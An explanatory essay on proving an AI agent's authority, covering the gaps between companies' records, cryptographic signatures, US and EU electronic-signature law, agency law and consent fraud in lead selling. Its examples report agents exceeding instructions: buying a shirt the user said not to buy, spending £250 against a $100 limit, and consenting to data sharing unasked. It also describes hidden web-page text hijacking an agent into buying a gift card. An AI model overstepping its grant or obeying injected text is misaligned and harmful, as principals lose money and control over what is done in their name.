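# Proving that an AI agent was authorized to act for someone

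## What a record of an agent's authority has to show

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks in other systems on behalf of a person or an organization. It can buy goods, send emails, sign forms, move money and cancel subscriptions, often while the person is doing something else. When someone later disputes one of these actions, the main questions are whether the person authorized it and what evidence of that remains. The evidence is usually scattered, because one instruction can set off actions across several companies, and each company records only its own part.

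Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gives an example in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A shopper tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. When the shopper challenges the charge, the retailer produces a record of an order through the shopper's account, the company that runs the agent produces the instruction not to buy, and the payment service produces a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, yet none of them links the charge to the task the shopper set.

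The sale can go through without any fault at the store. The shopper may have given the agent's application standing access to the store account weeks earlier. The application can still present an access token, a piece of data that the store accepts as evidence of permission, and the token covers checkout. The retailer never sees the instruction not to buy, which stays inside the agent company's systems. Similarly, a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), which reported on a banking conference in November.

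The stakes can be much higher than the price of a shirt. A $40,000 transfer or a refill of someone's prescription could leave the same gap between the companies' records, as Luitel points out in an essay that also ran in Stuff as *An AI agent spent your money* (2026).

Such agents reached a mass public only in the autumn of 2026. In September, Meta launched Muse, an agent that books, buys and negotiates for its user (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI's rival Dots, which can send emails and make purchases, required a $100 monthly plan until December 2, when the company opened Dots to $20 subscribers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

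Target's chief executive said in November that agents still accounted for only a small amount of sales. But the agents that do shop often make mistakes. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Some of the others ended in wrong purchases, any of which could lead to a dispute.

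### The parties, and three things that are easy to confuse

The principal is the person or organization the agent acts for, which in the example is the shopper. The agent provider is the company that builds or runs the agent. A relying party is anyone who acts on the agent's request, here the retailer and the payment service. A grant is the principal's act of giving the agent authority, or the record of that act. The scope of a grant is the actions, amounts, counterparties and period it covers. The scope may include constraints, which are limits that software can check, such as a maximum price of $30.

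The agent is a party only in a loose sense, because it has no authority except what a principal gives it. But the log of what the agent did, which is much of the evidence, often comes from the agent or its provider. The provider has an interest in the outcome of a dispute over a purchase, which is one reason it matters who wrote each record.

A relying party that receives a request from an agent can check three things, which are easy to confuse. It can identify the agent by confirming that the request comes from a particular provider's software. It can authenticate the user by confirming that the person behind an account is who they claim to be. Or it can ask for proof of authority, which is evidence that this user allowed this agent to do this thing. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) holds that an outside party should be able to verify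 all three: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that the agent has the permissions it needs for specific actions.

The retailer in the shirt example could have had perfect answers on the first two points and still shipped an unwanted shirt. South and colleagues describe a less obvious failure, in which a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials that carry no information about the agent's limits. The login is genuine, but the portal wrongly assumes that the agent has a physician's full capabilities. It opens every patient record, including a video assessment that the text-only agent cannot process. The agent produces a diagnosis from the text alone, with a standard caveat that the physician overlooks.

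A service often cannot tell that an agent is present. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, South and colleagues (2025) warn that agents frequently act in ways that look the same as the user acting directly. The record then shows the user doing something they may never have known about. Even when a service can identify an agent, it may mistake the agent's registration for permission. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) explain in *Provable Authority* that a registration entry establishes what a piece of software is, but not what it may do. They work for ChainIT, which has an authority-checking system to promote, but the distinction does not depend on the product. An academic survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), similarly distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from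 delegation, which limits the authority that passes to the agent.

### The questions a record must answer

Luitel's shirt dispute comes down to whether this agent, acting for this person, took this action within the limits of this task. That sentence packs several questions together, and a record can answer some of them while leaving the others open. Taken apart, they are:

1. Who gave the authority?
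2. Which agent received it?
3. What did it cover?
4. When did the principal give it?
5. Was it still in force when the agent acted?
6. Did this particular action fall within it?
7. What did the principal see when approving?

The identity questions are harder than they look because companies label the same people and programs differently. A retailer may recognize the agent provider without knowing which of its many agents placed the order, and the payment service may list the same customer under another identifier. Luitel's Fortune article compares this with research on data breaches, where one organization's history splits into several incomplete ones when the identifiers don't match. Even a correctly matched account may not identify a person. If two members of a household share a store login, a record of the account does not show which of them gave the instruction.

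It is harder to show what a person authorized when they use an agent than when they use older software. Clicking a button or submitting a form leaves a fairly clear trace of what the person asked for. An agent may instead get a scanned invoice and a spoken command, or a long email thread with "deal with this" at the top, and it has to work out what the person has allowed. The OpenID paper by South and others gives this ambiguity as a main reason agents need new methods of authorization.

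A usable grant therefore has to be more specific than the request that prompted it. According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), the user should know which agent gets access, to which data, for how long, which actions it may take and which of them need a separate confirmation. The paper also calls for authority to be granted in small pieces, so that a user can allow one task without allowing another. The shopper in the example needed to let the agent search without letting it buy.

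Authority can change after someone grants it, so the record has to show the state of the grant at the moment of the action, including any limit or withdrawal made since the original grant. The store's token was valid on the day of the purchase, but it was based on a permission from weeks before, and the newer instruction was narrower. The problem is older than AI. Blackburn and colleagues mention a finance director whose delegation the company has since amended. A record with only the date of the original grant would make both the director and the shopping agent look properly authorized.

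To show that an action fell within the grant, a record has to include both the grant's limits and the actual item, price and recipient. Sometimes it also has to include details of other actions. Suppose a principal gives an agent $100 to spend, and the agent places two $60 orders at the same instant. Each order passes when checked against the full $100, but together they exceed the limit, and a record of only one order would not show this.

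Finally, the record has to show what the principal saw, because what people approve on a screen can differ from what is in the file the system carries out. Blackburn and colleagues describe a company that requires two people to approve a batch of bank payments. Both properly approve the batch on a screen, but the screen does not match the file the company then sends to the bank. An entry reading "approved by two users" would be true, but it would not show whether they approved the payments in that file.

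### Hashes, keys and signatures

Most proposals for better records use the same few cryptographic tools, and people often claim more for these tools than the mathematics supports.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and any change to the file gives a different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into a string that begins 185f8db3 and has no visible relation to the first. So if a shopper and a retailer each hold the hash of a document that reads "one shirt, $30 at most", neither can later pass off a version that reads "$300". A hash does not show who made the document, though, because anyone can compute one.

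Keys link the record to a particular party. A program generates a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the owner can give to anyone. Anyone with the public key can use it to check what the private key has produced, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. In a toy version of RSA, a long-established scheme, the public key might be the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key the number 7.

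A digital signature combines the two tools. Say the hash of the shirt document is 4 (real hashes are vastly larger). To sign, the owner of the private key raises 4 to the 7th power to get 16,384, then divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature, which travels with the document. The retailer, who has only the public key, raises 16 to the 3rd power to get 4,096, then divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. The retailer then hashes the document it received. If the result is 4, the signature is valid. If someone has changed $30 to $300 on the way, the hash will be different and the check will fail. With numbers this small, anyone can work out the private key by noticing that 33 is 3 times 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, which no publicly known method can factor in a practical amount of time.

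A valid signature is strong evidence that whoever controlled the private key signed exactly this document. Payment protocols for agents build on this with signed grants, or mandates. But the signer may not be the principal. In the design Luitel sketches, the agent provider signs a record that links the shopper's account, the agent and the task. Retailers can then check who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it. This gives them an authenticated statement from the provider about what the shopper approved, which is useful but is not the shopper's own signature.

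A signature also doesn't prove that the action was within the agent's authority. Blackburn and colleagues note that an agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside its purpose, after the principal's own authority has changed, or on details that differ from those a human approved.

A signature also doesn't show what the signer understood. Suppose the shopper taps "approve" under the words "shopping task, up to $30", taking this to mean a search. The signature still verifies. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) states that neither a confirmation nor a grant shows what the person understood, and that even a complete set of records can't establish it. This is why the list above includes what the principal saw. A system can store the text and amounts that were on the screen, and a later reader can infer what a reasonable person would have taken them to mean, which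 is about the best evidence available of what the principal understood.

### Integrity and completeness

Signatures and hashes help protect a log's integrity, which means that nobody has altered its entries since they were written. They do much less to ensure completeness, which means that the log contains every relevant event. Financial auditors make a similar distinction, testing separately whether the recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded.

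Zhao and colleagues illustrate the gap with an invented case in which a firm uses an agent to email documents to outsiders. The agent's log is signed, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, and all the checks succeed. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, the server that every outgoing email must pass through, shows four.

The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account. The signatures cannot show which of these happened, because an event that was never recorded does not change the other entries or any of the signatures.

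The gap came to light only because the gateway keeps an independent record, which is a record of the same events kept by a party that neither the agent nor its provider controls. The shirt purchase already has two, since the retailer and the payment service record sales for their own reasons. If the agent's log recorded the search perfectly but left out the checkout, you could find the omission from the retailer's order. But an independent record covers only the events that reach it, so the gateway's list would also be missing any email sent through another server.

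## What electronic signature law accepts as proof

An American court hearing a case about a disputed purchase will probably start from laws that predate shopping agents by two decades. The main one is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, with official comments from its drafters. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. Congress passed a federal counterpart, the ESIGN Act, in 2000.

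Lawmakers wrote both statutes to stop courts from rejecting a contract or signature just because it was electronic. UETA's drafters stress that it is not a general contracting statute, and they leave matters such as mistake and authority to existing law. UETA applies to the sale of a shirt, but not to payment by check or bank transfer, which has separate rules.

### When an agent's act counts as the user's

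Attribution is the legal finding that an electronic act was a particular person's. Under section 9 of UETA, a record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". Anyone can show this "in any manner", including with evidence of how well a security procedure worked. The comments define security procedures broadly enough to cover public-key cryptography, a PIN or a phone call to confirm who sent an order. UETA attaches no presumption to any of them, though a stronger procedure is more persuasive evidence. A digital signature therefore has no special status, and somebody still has to explain to the court what it shows.

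A signature also requires an intention to sign. According to the comments, a person may use a private key only to get into a system, without meaning to sign anything. This matters for agents because they often hold keys or tokens to get into systems.

Under UETA, a person's acts include those of an "electronic agent", a program that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to records without an individual's review. In the examples in the comments to section 9, a purchase order counts as a person's own when the person types their name on it, when an employee types that name with the person's authority, or when the person's computer sends the order automatically because stock figures fall within limits the person has set.

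Section 14 of UETA adds that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* and the Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction* use almost the same words. According to UETA's comments, the intention that a contract needs comes from how the machine is programmed and used.

ESIGN likewise bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define what makes an action attributable. The Senate report on an earlier version of the bill left the question to common law, according to a newsletter from TinyFish, a company that makes web agents.

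These rules allow an agent's act to bind someone, but don't specify what proves that the agent was authorized. Authority is a given in UETA's examples, where the employee has permission and the stock program stays within its limits. The comments don't work through a case in which the program exceeds its limits, or explain how anyone would prove that it had.

Section 10 of UETA offers some relief for mistakes. Suppose a buyer means to order 100 widgets but types 1,000 on a seller's automated site, which gives no chance to catch or correct the error. The buyer is not bound by the order if they promptly tell the seller, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and do not use or benefit from them. The seller cannot remove this right by contract.

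The official comments limit the rule to errors a person makes when dealing with the other side's software. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests more broadly that the rule would let people avoid purchases their own shopping agents make. But if the buyer's own agent types 1,000, that is a system error, which normally falls under the general law of mistake. The rule could still help someone who mistypes a request to a retailer's shopping assistant. It is less clear how it would apply to Amazon's "Buy For Me", which passes a customer's payment and address details to outside merchants, because Amazon and the customer are both using the agent.

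### An agent that exceeds its instructions

Agency law, which determines when one person's acts bind another, is the existing law that matters most here. American courts often look to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. It treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it rather than as a legal agent, so a court would have to apply the Restatement's rules on authority to software by analogy.

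Proskauer gives a test case in which a user asks an agent to buy running shoes for under $100, and the agent buys a pair from the UK for £250.

An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed to it, that the principal wants it to act. Courts would have trouble deciding what software believes, so they would probably ask how a reasonable person would have read the instruction. No reasonable person would read "under $100" as permission to spend £250, so the agent had no actual authority to buy these shoes.

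Proskauer also imagines a closer case, in which a user asks for a New York City hotel for a conference in lower Manhattan and the agent books a cheaper one in Queens. Queens is in New York City, so the words of the request allow it. Whether the user's instructions as a whole allow it depends on what else the agent knew, such as the conference address. The evidence for that is the full instruction and its context, which the hotel usually won't have.

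Actual authority also covers steps necessary to complete the task. TinyFish describes an experiment in which researchers asked an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent also consented to the site sharing the user's data for personalized advertising, because it had concluded that the site required this. The consent was arguably part of the job if the site did require it, but that argument mostly fails if the user could have subscribed without sharing data. A copy of the page might show whether consent was required, but a log that showed only a ticked box would not.

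Apparent authority protects a seller who reasonably believes that an agent has authority, if that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. If the user openly linked the agent to a store account and a saved card, the shoe seller has a good argument that it could rely on that link. A private $100 limit would not help the user, because the seller had no way to know about it. But if the agent sent the limit with the order, the seller could not reasonably believe that the agent was free to spend £250. A user therefore has good reason to want the seller to receive the limits.

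An agent cannot create apparent authority just by vouching for itself. If the provider tells the store that the user approved a purchase, the store still has to connect that statement to the user, perhaps through an agreement that lets the provider speak for the user. Apparent authority also fits badly when the store does not know an agent is involved and thinks it is dealing with the user directly. The store's better argument is then that the login was the user's act under section 9.

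A user ratifies a purchase if they learn what the agent did and accept it, which binds them as if they had authorized it from the start. Wearing the £250 shoes after seeing the bill would probably be enough. But the user has to know the important facts, so a notification that left out the price would be weak evidence. The user also has to accept the whole deal, and cannot keep the shoes while insisting on paying $100. To prove ratification, the seller needs records showing what the user learned after the purchase, when they learned it and what they did next.

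### Strict attribution or defenses

A language-model agent fits the wording of the statutes fairly easily. UETA's definition of an "electronic agent" depends on whether a person reviews the action, not on how the software works. ESIGN's definition is nearly the same but refers to review "at the time of the action or response". The Future of Privacy Forum and Proskauer both think AI agents could qualify.

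The doubts come mainly from UETA's comments. Its drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming. But they also foresaw that AI might one day learn from experience and write itself new instructions, and said that courts could then interpret the definition of "electronic agent" to recognize such abilities. This seems to favor including AI agents rather than excluding them. A court could still accept that an AI agent is an "electronic agent" and have to decide whether everything it does is attributable to the user.

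The case for strict attribution is that the user chose the agent, benefits from it and is usually the only one who knows the instructions. UETA's introductory note supports this view, stating that the actions of machines that people program and use will bind the user. According to TinyFish, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin go furthest. They argue that contract law judges people by their outward conduct rather than their private intentions, so someone who sends out an AI agent to make contracts can't escape one by claiming not to know what the agent did.

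The case against it starts from the comment that intention comes from the "programing and use" of a machine. A business that sets its own reorder levels both programs the machine and uses it. With a shopping agent, the provider programs it and the shopper uses it, and they may want different things. Proskauer suggests that a developer might design an agent to favor a partner's store even when its products are a poor value for the user. It would be odd to treat that preference as the shopper's intention.

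According to TinyFish, a working group proposed a compromise to UETA's drafters in a 1999 memorandum. The law would treat an agent's operations as the user's acts, but the user could raise defenses such as lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The final act does not include this list, although the comments to section 9 allow a person to show fraud, forgery or another invalidating cause.

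Hijacking looks like the strongest of these defenses. If hidden text on a web page causes an agent to buy a gift card for a stranger, the stranger is using the agent much as a thief would use a stolen password, and the user can reasonably argue that the purchase was not their act. The comments to section 9 say that a business might need evidence of a security procedure to overcome a claim that a hacker intervened, which implies that such a claim could otherwise succeed.

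Arguing that the agent malfunctioned is less likely to succeed. The Restatement treats a faulty program like any other faulty tool, even if the user could not have anticipated the fault. A defense based on unpredictability alone would probably be too broad. Language models are somewhat unpredictable in almost everything they do, so sellers could never be sure that an agent's order would stand.

There is little case law. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that algorithms had made at about 250 times the market rate. One side argued that the trades were a mistake, so the court had to decide what the parties knew. It looked at what the programmers knew, because the programs were deterministic and always produced the same outputs from the same inputs. TinyFish points out that the court tied its reasoning to deterministic programs. The programmer of a language-model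 agent generally can't predict a particular purchase, so examining what the programmer knew would reveal much less.

A user who is held to a contract with the seller may still try to recover the loss from the agent's developer. According to Proskauer, though, the terms of service for early agent devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the devices did and required users to cover claims against the developer. A court might refuse to enforce terms that are too hidden or too one-sided.

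The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), written by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) for countries to adopt, lets the parties to a contract agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed on one, the law attributes an action to the person who used the system for that purpose. Attribution therefore does not depend on whether the person intended or reviewed the particular action.

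Under the model law, the other party also cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. In the shoe example, the user might well have had no reason to expect the purchase, but a seller who never saw the $100 limit could probably still enforce the sale. The result might be different in another of Proskauer's examples, in which an agent misreads a request for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and orders 101 two-packs. A pet store that gets such an order from an ordinary household has some reason to suspect a mistake. In both cases, a record of what the seller could see would be important evidence. The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it.

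### What courts ask for when someone denies signing

Many more cases involve people who deny having signed something electronically. Several of the most detailed are California cases in which an employer or other company wants to send a dispute to private arbitration and the other side denies agreeing to it. The signers in these cases are human, but the outcomes depend on section 9 of UETA, which California has adopted.

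One of the most influential cases is *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto Group* (2014). Ernesto Ruiz, a service technician, sued his employer over unpaid overtime and other wage claims, according to a case summary from Midpage. The employer produced an arbitration agreement with his electronic signature, a date and a time. Ruiz did not recall signing it. A manager declared that Ruiz had signed it, and later added that every employee had to log in with a unique ID and password to review and sign the form.

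The employer lost because the manager never explained that only someone using Ruiz's login could have put his name on the agreement, or that the printed time was when the signature was made. The court said that proving these points was "not a difficult evidentiary burden to meet" (quoted in Shaw Law Group, 2015).

The missing explanation appeared in the California Court of Appeal's *Espejo v. Southern California Permanente Medical Group* (2016). Jay Espejo, a doctor, remembered signing his employment contract online but not the arbitration agreement that bore his signature from one minute later. His employer had gone to court four days before the *Ruiz* decision came out, and its first declarations were about as thin as those in *Ruiz*. It then filed a more detailed one from a systems consultant, who went through the process step by step:

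- The employer gave each applicant a private username and password by phone.
- The applicant had to choose a new password before going any further.
- The applicant then had to agree to sign electronically.
- Each document had its own prompt to accept or decline.
- The signature line showed whatever name the applicant typed, and the system added the date, time and IP address.

The consultant concluded that only someone with Espejo's username and password could have placed his name there, and the court accepted this as proof that the signature was his act. The signature was much like the one in *Ruiz*, but the outcome differed because a witness could explain how it got there.

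That explanation is still needed when a contract was signed through a well-known signing service, as the California Court of Appeal's *Fabian v. Renovate America, Inc.* (2019) shows. Rosa Fabian said that she had discussed financing for solar panels only by phone and had never received anything to sign. The company had a contract with her name, the words "DocuSigned by:", a 15-character code and a line reading "ID Verification Complete". But it offered no evidence about who sent her the contract, how it reached her, how her signature got onto it or how anyone had verified her identity. Its witness did not explain what the code meant. The court upheld the decision against the company.

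In *Nampeera v. CMG Mortgage* (2026), the California Court of Appeal found that a mortgage lender's DocuSign certificates of completion were not enough to prove that two employees had signed. The certificates had codes that matched the employees' signatures. But the employees said that the lender had set up their work email accounts and passwords, and that its IT department and their supervisors could get into the accounts. The lender objected that nobody had shown that anyone else had used this access. The court replied that the lender had to answer the employees' point, and had not shown how its process would keep out another person with access to the email. The opinion is unpublished, so parties generally cannot cite it as precedent in California.

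Similar gaps in evidence decided other cases. In *Bannister v. Marinidence*, an employee presented evidence that the human resources manager had completed onboarding for other employees without their involvement, according to Seyfarth, a law firm. In *Garcia v. Stoneledge Furniture LLC*, 102 Cal. App. 5th 41 (2024), another onboarding dispute, the employer lost because its evidence did not show that only the employee could have signed, according to Proskauer's summary.

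Courts can still accept such evidence after these decisions. In both *Fabian* and *Nampeera*, the company had lost in the trial court, and the appeals court would have reversed only if the evidence had compelled a finding for the company. Another trial judge might have found the DocuSign certificates convincing.

A person can also dispute a signature fairly easily. The company can first produce a copy of the agreement. The other person then needs only enough evidence to put the signature in doubt, and saying that they don't remember signing may suffice. The company must then show that the signature is more likely than not authentic. One California court, in *Iyere v. Wise Auto Group*, reasoned that people can recognize their own handwriting but can't tell from a printed name whether they signed electronically. Another had treated handwritten and electronic signatures alike. Watson, in *California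 Court of Appeal Calls Into Question Evidentiary Value of Electronic Signatures*, advises businesses to consider requiring physical signatures until the courts settle this, but that is impractical for an agent's purchases.

AI agents weaken the kind of proof that worked in *Espejo*. If Espejo had given an agent his username and password, evidence that someone used them would no longer show that he had signed. An employee who has connected an agent to their inbox could make much the same argument as the employees in *Nampeera*. The employer could reply that the agent's click was the employee's act under section 9, but then it might have to prove that the employee had allowed the agent to accept this kind of agreement.

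A case about a human representative suggests that an AI agent's own signature would not prove that the agent was authorized. In *Toal v. Tardif* (2009), which the *Espejo* opinion discusses, a lawyer signed an arbitration agreement for clients, one of whom denied authorizing it. The court held that the lawyer's signature alone did not prove that the clients had agreed.

### Getting records into evidence

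Before a judge or jury can weigh an agent's log, the court has to admit it. UETA's section 13 prevents a court from excluding a record solely because it is electronic, but the party offering it still has to lay the usual foundation. In federal courts, the main requirement comes from Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, under which the party has to offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the party claims. One way is to describe the system that produced the record and show that it gives accurate results.

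Two provisions that took effect in December 2017 can make this cheaper. Rule 902(13) lets a party submit a written certification instead of calling a witness to authenticate records generated by an electronic system. In the certification, a qualified person explains the system and why its results are accurate. Rule 902(14) allows the same for copies of electronic data, and an expert typically certifies that the copy's hash matches the original's. The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certification.

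Neither provision proves that a record's contents are true. If an agent's log contains the line "user approved £250" but the user never did, a perfect copy will have the same hash and the same false line. The committee that wrote the rules similarly warned in its notes that even if a certification shows that a printout of a web page is authentic, the defendant can still argue that somebody else put the statement there.

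A provider could probably certify that its server accurately records the time of each request. It would be harder to certify an entry in which the language model summarized what the user wanted, because models sometimes get this wrong.

The other side may also object that part of the log is hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally don't treat purely automatic output as hearsay, because no person made the statement. A note that the provider's employee typed into the log is a person's statement, so it would need an exception. The exception for routine business records may apply unless the other side shows that the source of the record or the way the provider prepared it makes it untrustworthy.

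### Signature levels and presumptions in the EU

European Union law favors particular technologies more than UETA does. The EU's 2014 eIDAS Regulation recognizes three levels of electronic signature. A simple electronic signature can be a typed name, if the person uses it to sign.

An advanced signature must be uniquely linked to the signer, be capable of identifying them, and reveal any later change to the document. The signer must also create it with data, usually a private key, that they can keep under their sole control with a high level of confidence. The sole-control condition is difficult to meet if an agent can use the key at any time.

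A qualified signature is an advanced signature made with a certified signature device, which may be a remote service, and a certificate from a provider that the government supervises. It has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature throughout the EU. The regulation does not give simple or advanced signatures this equivalence, but courts cannot reject them merely because they are not qualified.

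National law determines how much a qualified signature proves in court. German courts treat a declaration with a valid qualified signature as genuine unless the other side presents facts that raise serious doubt that the signer made it. Someone in Ruiz's position would therefore need to do more than say they did not remember signing.

The regulation itself requires courts to presume that data with a qualified electronic seal, which a company uses instead of a personal signature, came from that company and has not changed. Courts must also presume that the date and time on a qualified time stamp are accurate and that the stamped data is intact. If an agent provider used both on its logs, a court would presume that a log came from the provider and existed at the stated time, but not that the user had approved the purchases listed in it.

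Under the regulation, only a natural person can create an electronic signature, so an agent cannot be the signer. The principal could instead put a qualified signature on a grant that sets out what the agent may do. This should become easier for individuals because a 2024 amendment gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer digital identity wallets, with free qualified signatures for non-professional use. The signature would be strong evidence that the principal approved the grant, but not that a purchase stayed within its limits.

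## How lead sellers bundled and fabricated consent records

Disputes like *Espejo* usually involve one document and one company's records. In telemarketing, companies have bought and sold millions of consent records. A telemarketer that buys one, much like a store that gets an order from an AI agent, has to rely on another company's statement that a person it has never dealt with agreed to something.

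### Why consent became something to sell

A lead is a set of contact details for someone who might buy a product. *Insurance Marketing Coalition Limited v. FCC* (2025), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, describes how a typical comparison-shopping website produces one. A visitor who wants car insurance, for example, enters some personal details and agrees to let the site's partners contact them. The site matches the visitor with companies that offer car insurance and sells the details to those companies. It may also sell the lead to an aggregator, which combines leads from many sites and resells them to merchants or other aggregators.

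Buyers want a consent record with each phone number because of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), which Congress passed in 1991. With some exceptions, it bars calls that use an autodialer or a prerecorded voice unless the person called has given "prior express consent", which the caller has to prove. Someone who receives an unlawful robocall can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or willfully.

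A 2012 Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rule requires written consent for marketing robocalls. The person must sign an agreement that clearly authorizes the seller to make such calls to a particular number and conspicuously discloses that authorization. Under the ESIGN Act, a click on a web form can be the signature if the person means it as one.

The operator of the website that collects the consent also writes the record of it, and can make more money by inventing or exaggerating the consent. A lead without consent is worth little to a robocaller, and the operator can sell a lead to many buyers if the consent covers many companies. Buyers also pay more for a lead from the last few minutes than for an old one, so the operator has a reason to record a later date. The operator gets paid at the sale, which may be months before anyone questions the record.

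The aggregator earns nothing on leads it rejects, so it has little reason to look for bad ones. The caller has more to lose, since one operator sold leads for as little as five cents and the damages for a single unlawful call could equal the price of 10,000 of them. But most people who get an unwanted call never sue, and a caller can try to shift the risk by contract. One buyer had that operator accept sole responsibility for complying with the law. The person whose consent is being sold takes no part in these transactions and usually never sees the consent record.

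### Job listings and refinancing quotes

The five-cent leads came from Viceroy Media Solutions and its sister company, which ran the job-search sites quick-jobs.com and localjobsindex.com. The government sued both companies and their two owners in July 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Relief* (2023) describes the forms and the sales in detail, though its claims are allegations, not findings.

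A visitor to one of the sites typed in a job title and a zip code and clicked "Search Jobs". A pop-up window then appeared with a message that there were jobs nearby and fields for a name, email address and phone number. Each field had a red asterisk, which usually means an entry is required, and clicking the large blue "CONTINUE" button with the fields empty produced an error message. The visitor could skip the form, but only by finding one of two small links.

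A block of small gray text sat between the fields and the button. By clicking, the visitor agreed to hear from three named companies "or its partners" about "career alerts or other opportunities", including by prerecorded message. The partners' names appeared only if the visitor moved the mouse over the word "partners". At times there were at least 90 partners, and the government inferred from their names that they sold things like life insurance, cruises and disability services. The privacy policy, on another page, included a waiver of the visitor's rights under telemarketing law.

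Between August 2018 and September 2021, the companies allegedly sold at least 46.6 million leads to 37 clients for about $3.9 million, or roughly eight cents each. The government believed that tens of millions of robocalls followed. One client, the call center Yodel Technologies, bought about 4 million leads and allegedly made more than 14 million calls, relying on consents from the sites. Yodel was not on the list of partners, so even a visitor who read the whole list would not have seen its name.

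The companies' database saved the date and time of each click and gave each visitor a unique identifier, and buyers also received the visitor's IP address. These details could all be accurate even if the visitor thought they were looking for a job. They don't show what the visitor believed the click would do, which is the point in dispute.

The wording of the form also changed. In July 2020 an employee of one client asked for the text to cover "other opportunities" and "prerecorded messages", and within days one of the owners sent a screenshot of the new version. Another client asked the same owner to add some names to the partner list and remove others. An entry showing that somebody "accepted the terms" on a certain date is therefore of little use without a copy of the terms from that date.

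The government brought a similar case against Response Tree in January 2024, after a referral from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The company ran more than 50 websites, according to the FTC. One of them, PatriotRefi.com, offered mortgage refinancing quotes. Many or all of the people who filled in the form allegedly never got a quote and instead got robocalls about solar panels, hearing aids and extended car warranties. At its peak the company offered an average of 10,000 fresh leads a day, and on some days as many as 50,000.

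The consent text was careless as well as hard to read. As reproduced in Rothermel and Prapaisilp's *FTC Bans Lead Generator from Participating in Robocalls in $7 Million Settlement*, it began "By clicking Submit", but the button read "GET YOUR FAST FREE QUOTE". The text left a gap where the main caller's name should have been, so visitors agreed to calls from an unnamed caller "and their marketing partners". The calls were supposed to concern "related products and services", but hearing aids and mortgages do not seem related.

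The government also accused Response Tree of selling leads from other sources with false metadata that made them appear to come from its own sites. TCPAWorld's *2024 and the FTC Comes Out Swinging* (2024) recounts that some of those sites did not go online until after the company had sold the leads that supposedly came from them. A buyer who had tried to visit one of those sites at the time of the sale would have found that it was not online.

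Response Tree and its president settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The court's order banned them from the lead business and imposed a $7 million penalty, which it suspended because they could not pay, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Settles Suit Against Lead Generator*.

In both cases the government also argued that a website cannot collect consent to prerecorded calls and sell it on, however clear the form is, unless the website is the seller or the seller's legal agent. This argument rests on the FTC's own Telemarketing Sales Rule, which requires "the seller" to obtain a written agreement to prerecorded calls "by or on behalf of a specific seller". In a blog post quoted by TCPAWorld, the FTC told callers that they "can't just take the word of a vendor."

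### One seller at a time

The FCC tried to end bundling with a late 2023 rule that let a person authorize only one identified seller at a time to make marketing robocalls. One checkbox for calls "from Bank A and Bank B" would not count as consent, but a separate checkbox for each bank would. The calls also had to be "logically and topically associated" with what the person was doing when they agreed. Someone on a website for comparing car loans could not consent there to calls about debt consolidation.

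In one extreme case, the FCC took action against Urth Access, which made robocalls about student loans and relied on consents about unrelated topics. The list of potential callers had more than 5,000 names and was on a separate website.

The Insurance Marketing Coalition, a group that includes lead generators and the merchants that use them, challenged the rule. The Eleventh Circuit struck it down on January 24, 2025. The FCC had just postponed the start date by a year to wait for the decision, according to Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FCC’s TCPA One-to-One Consent Rule*.

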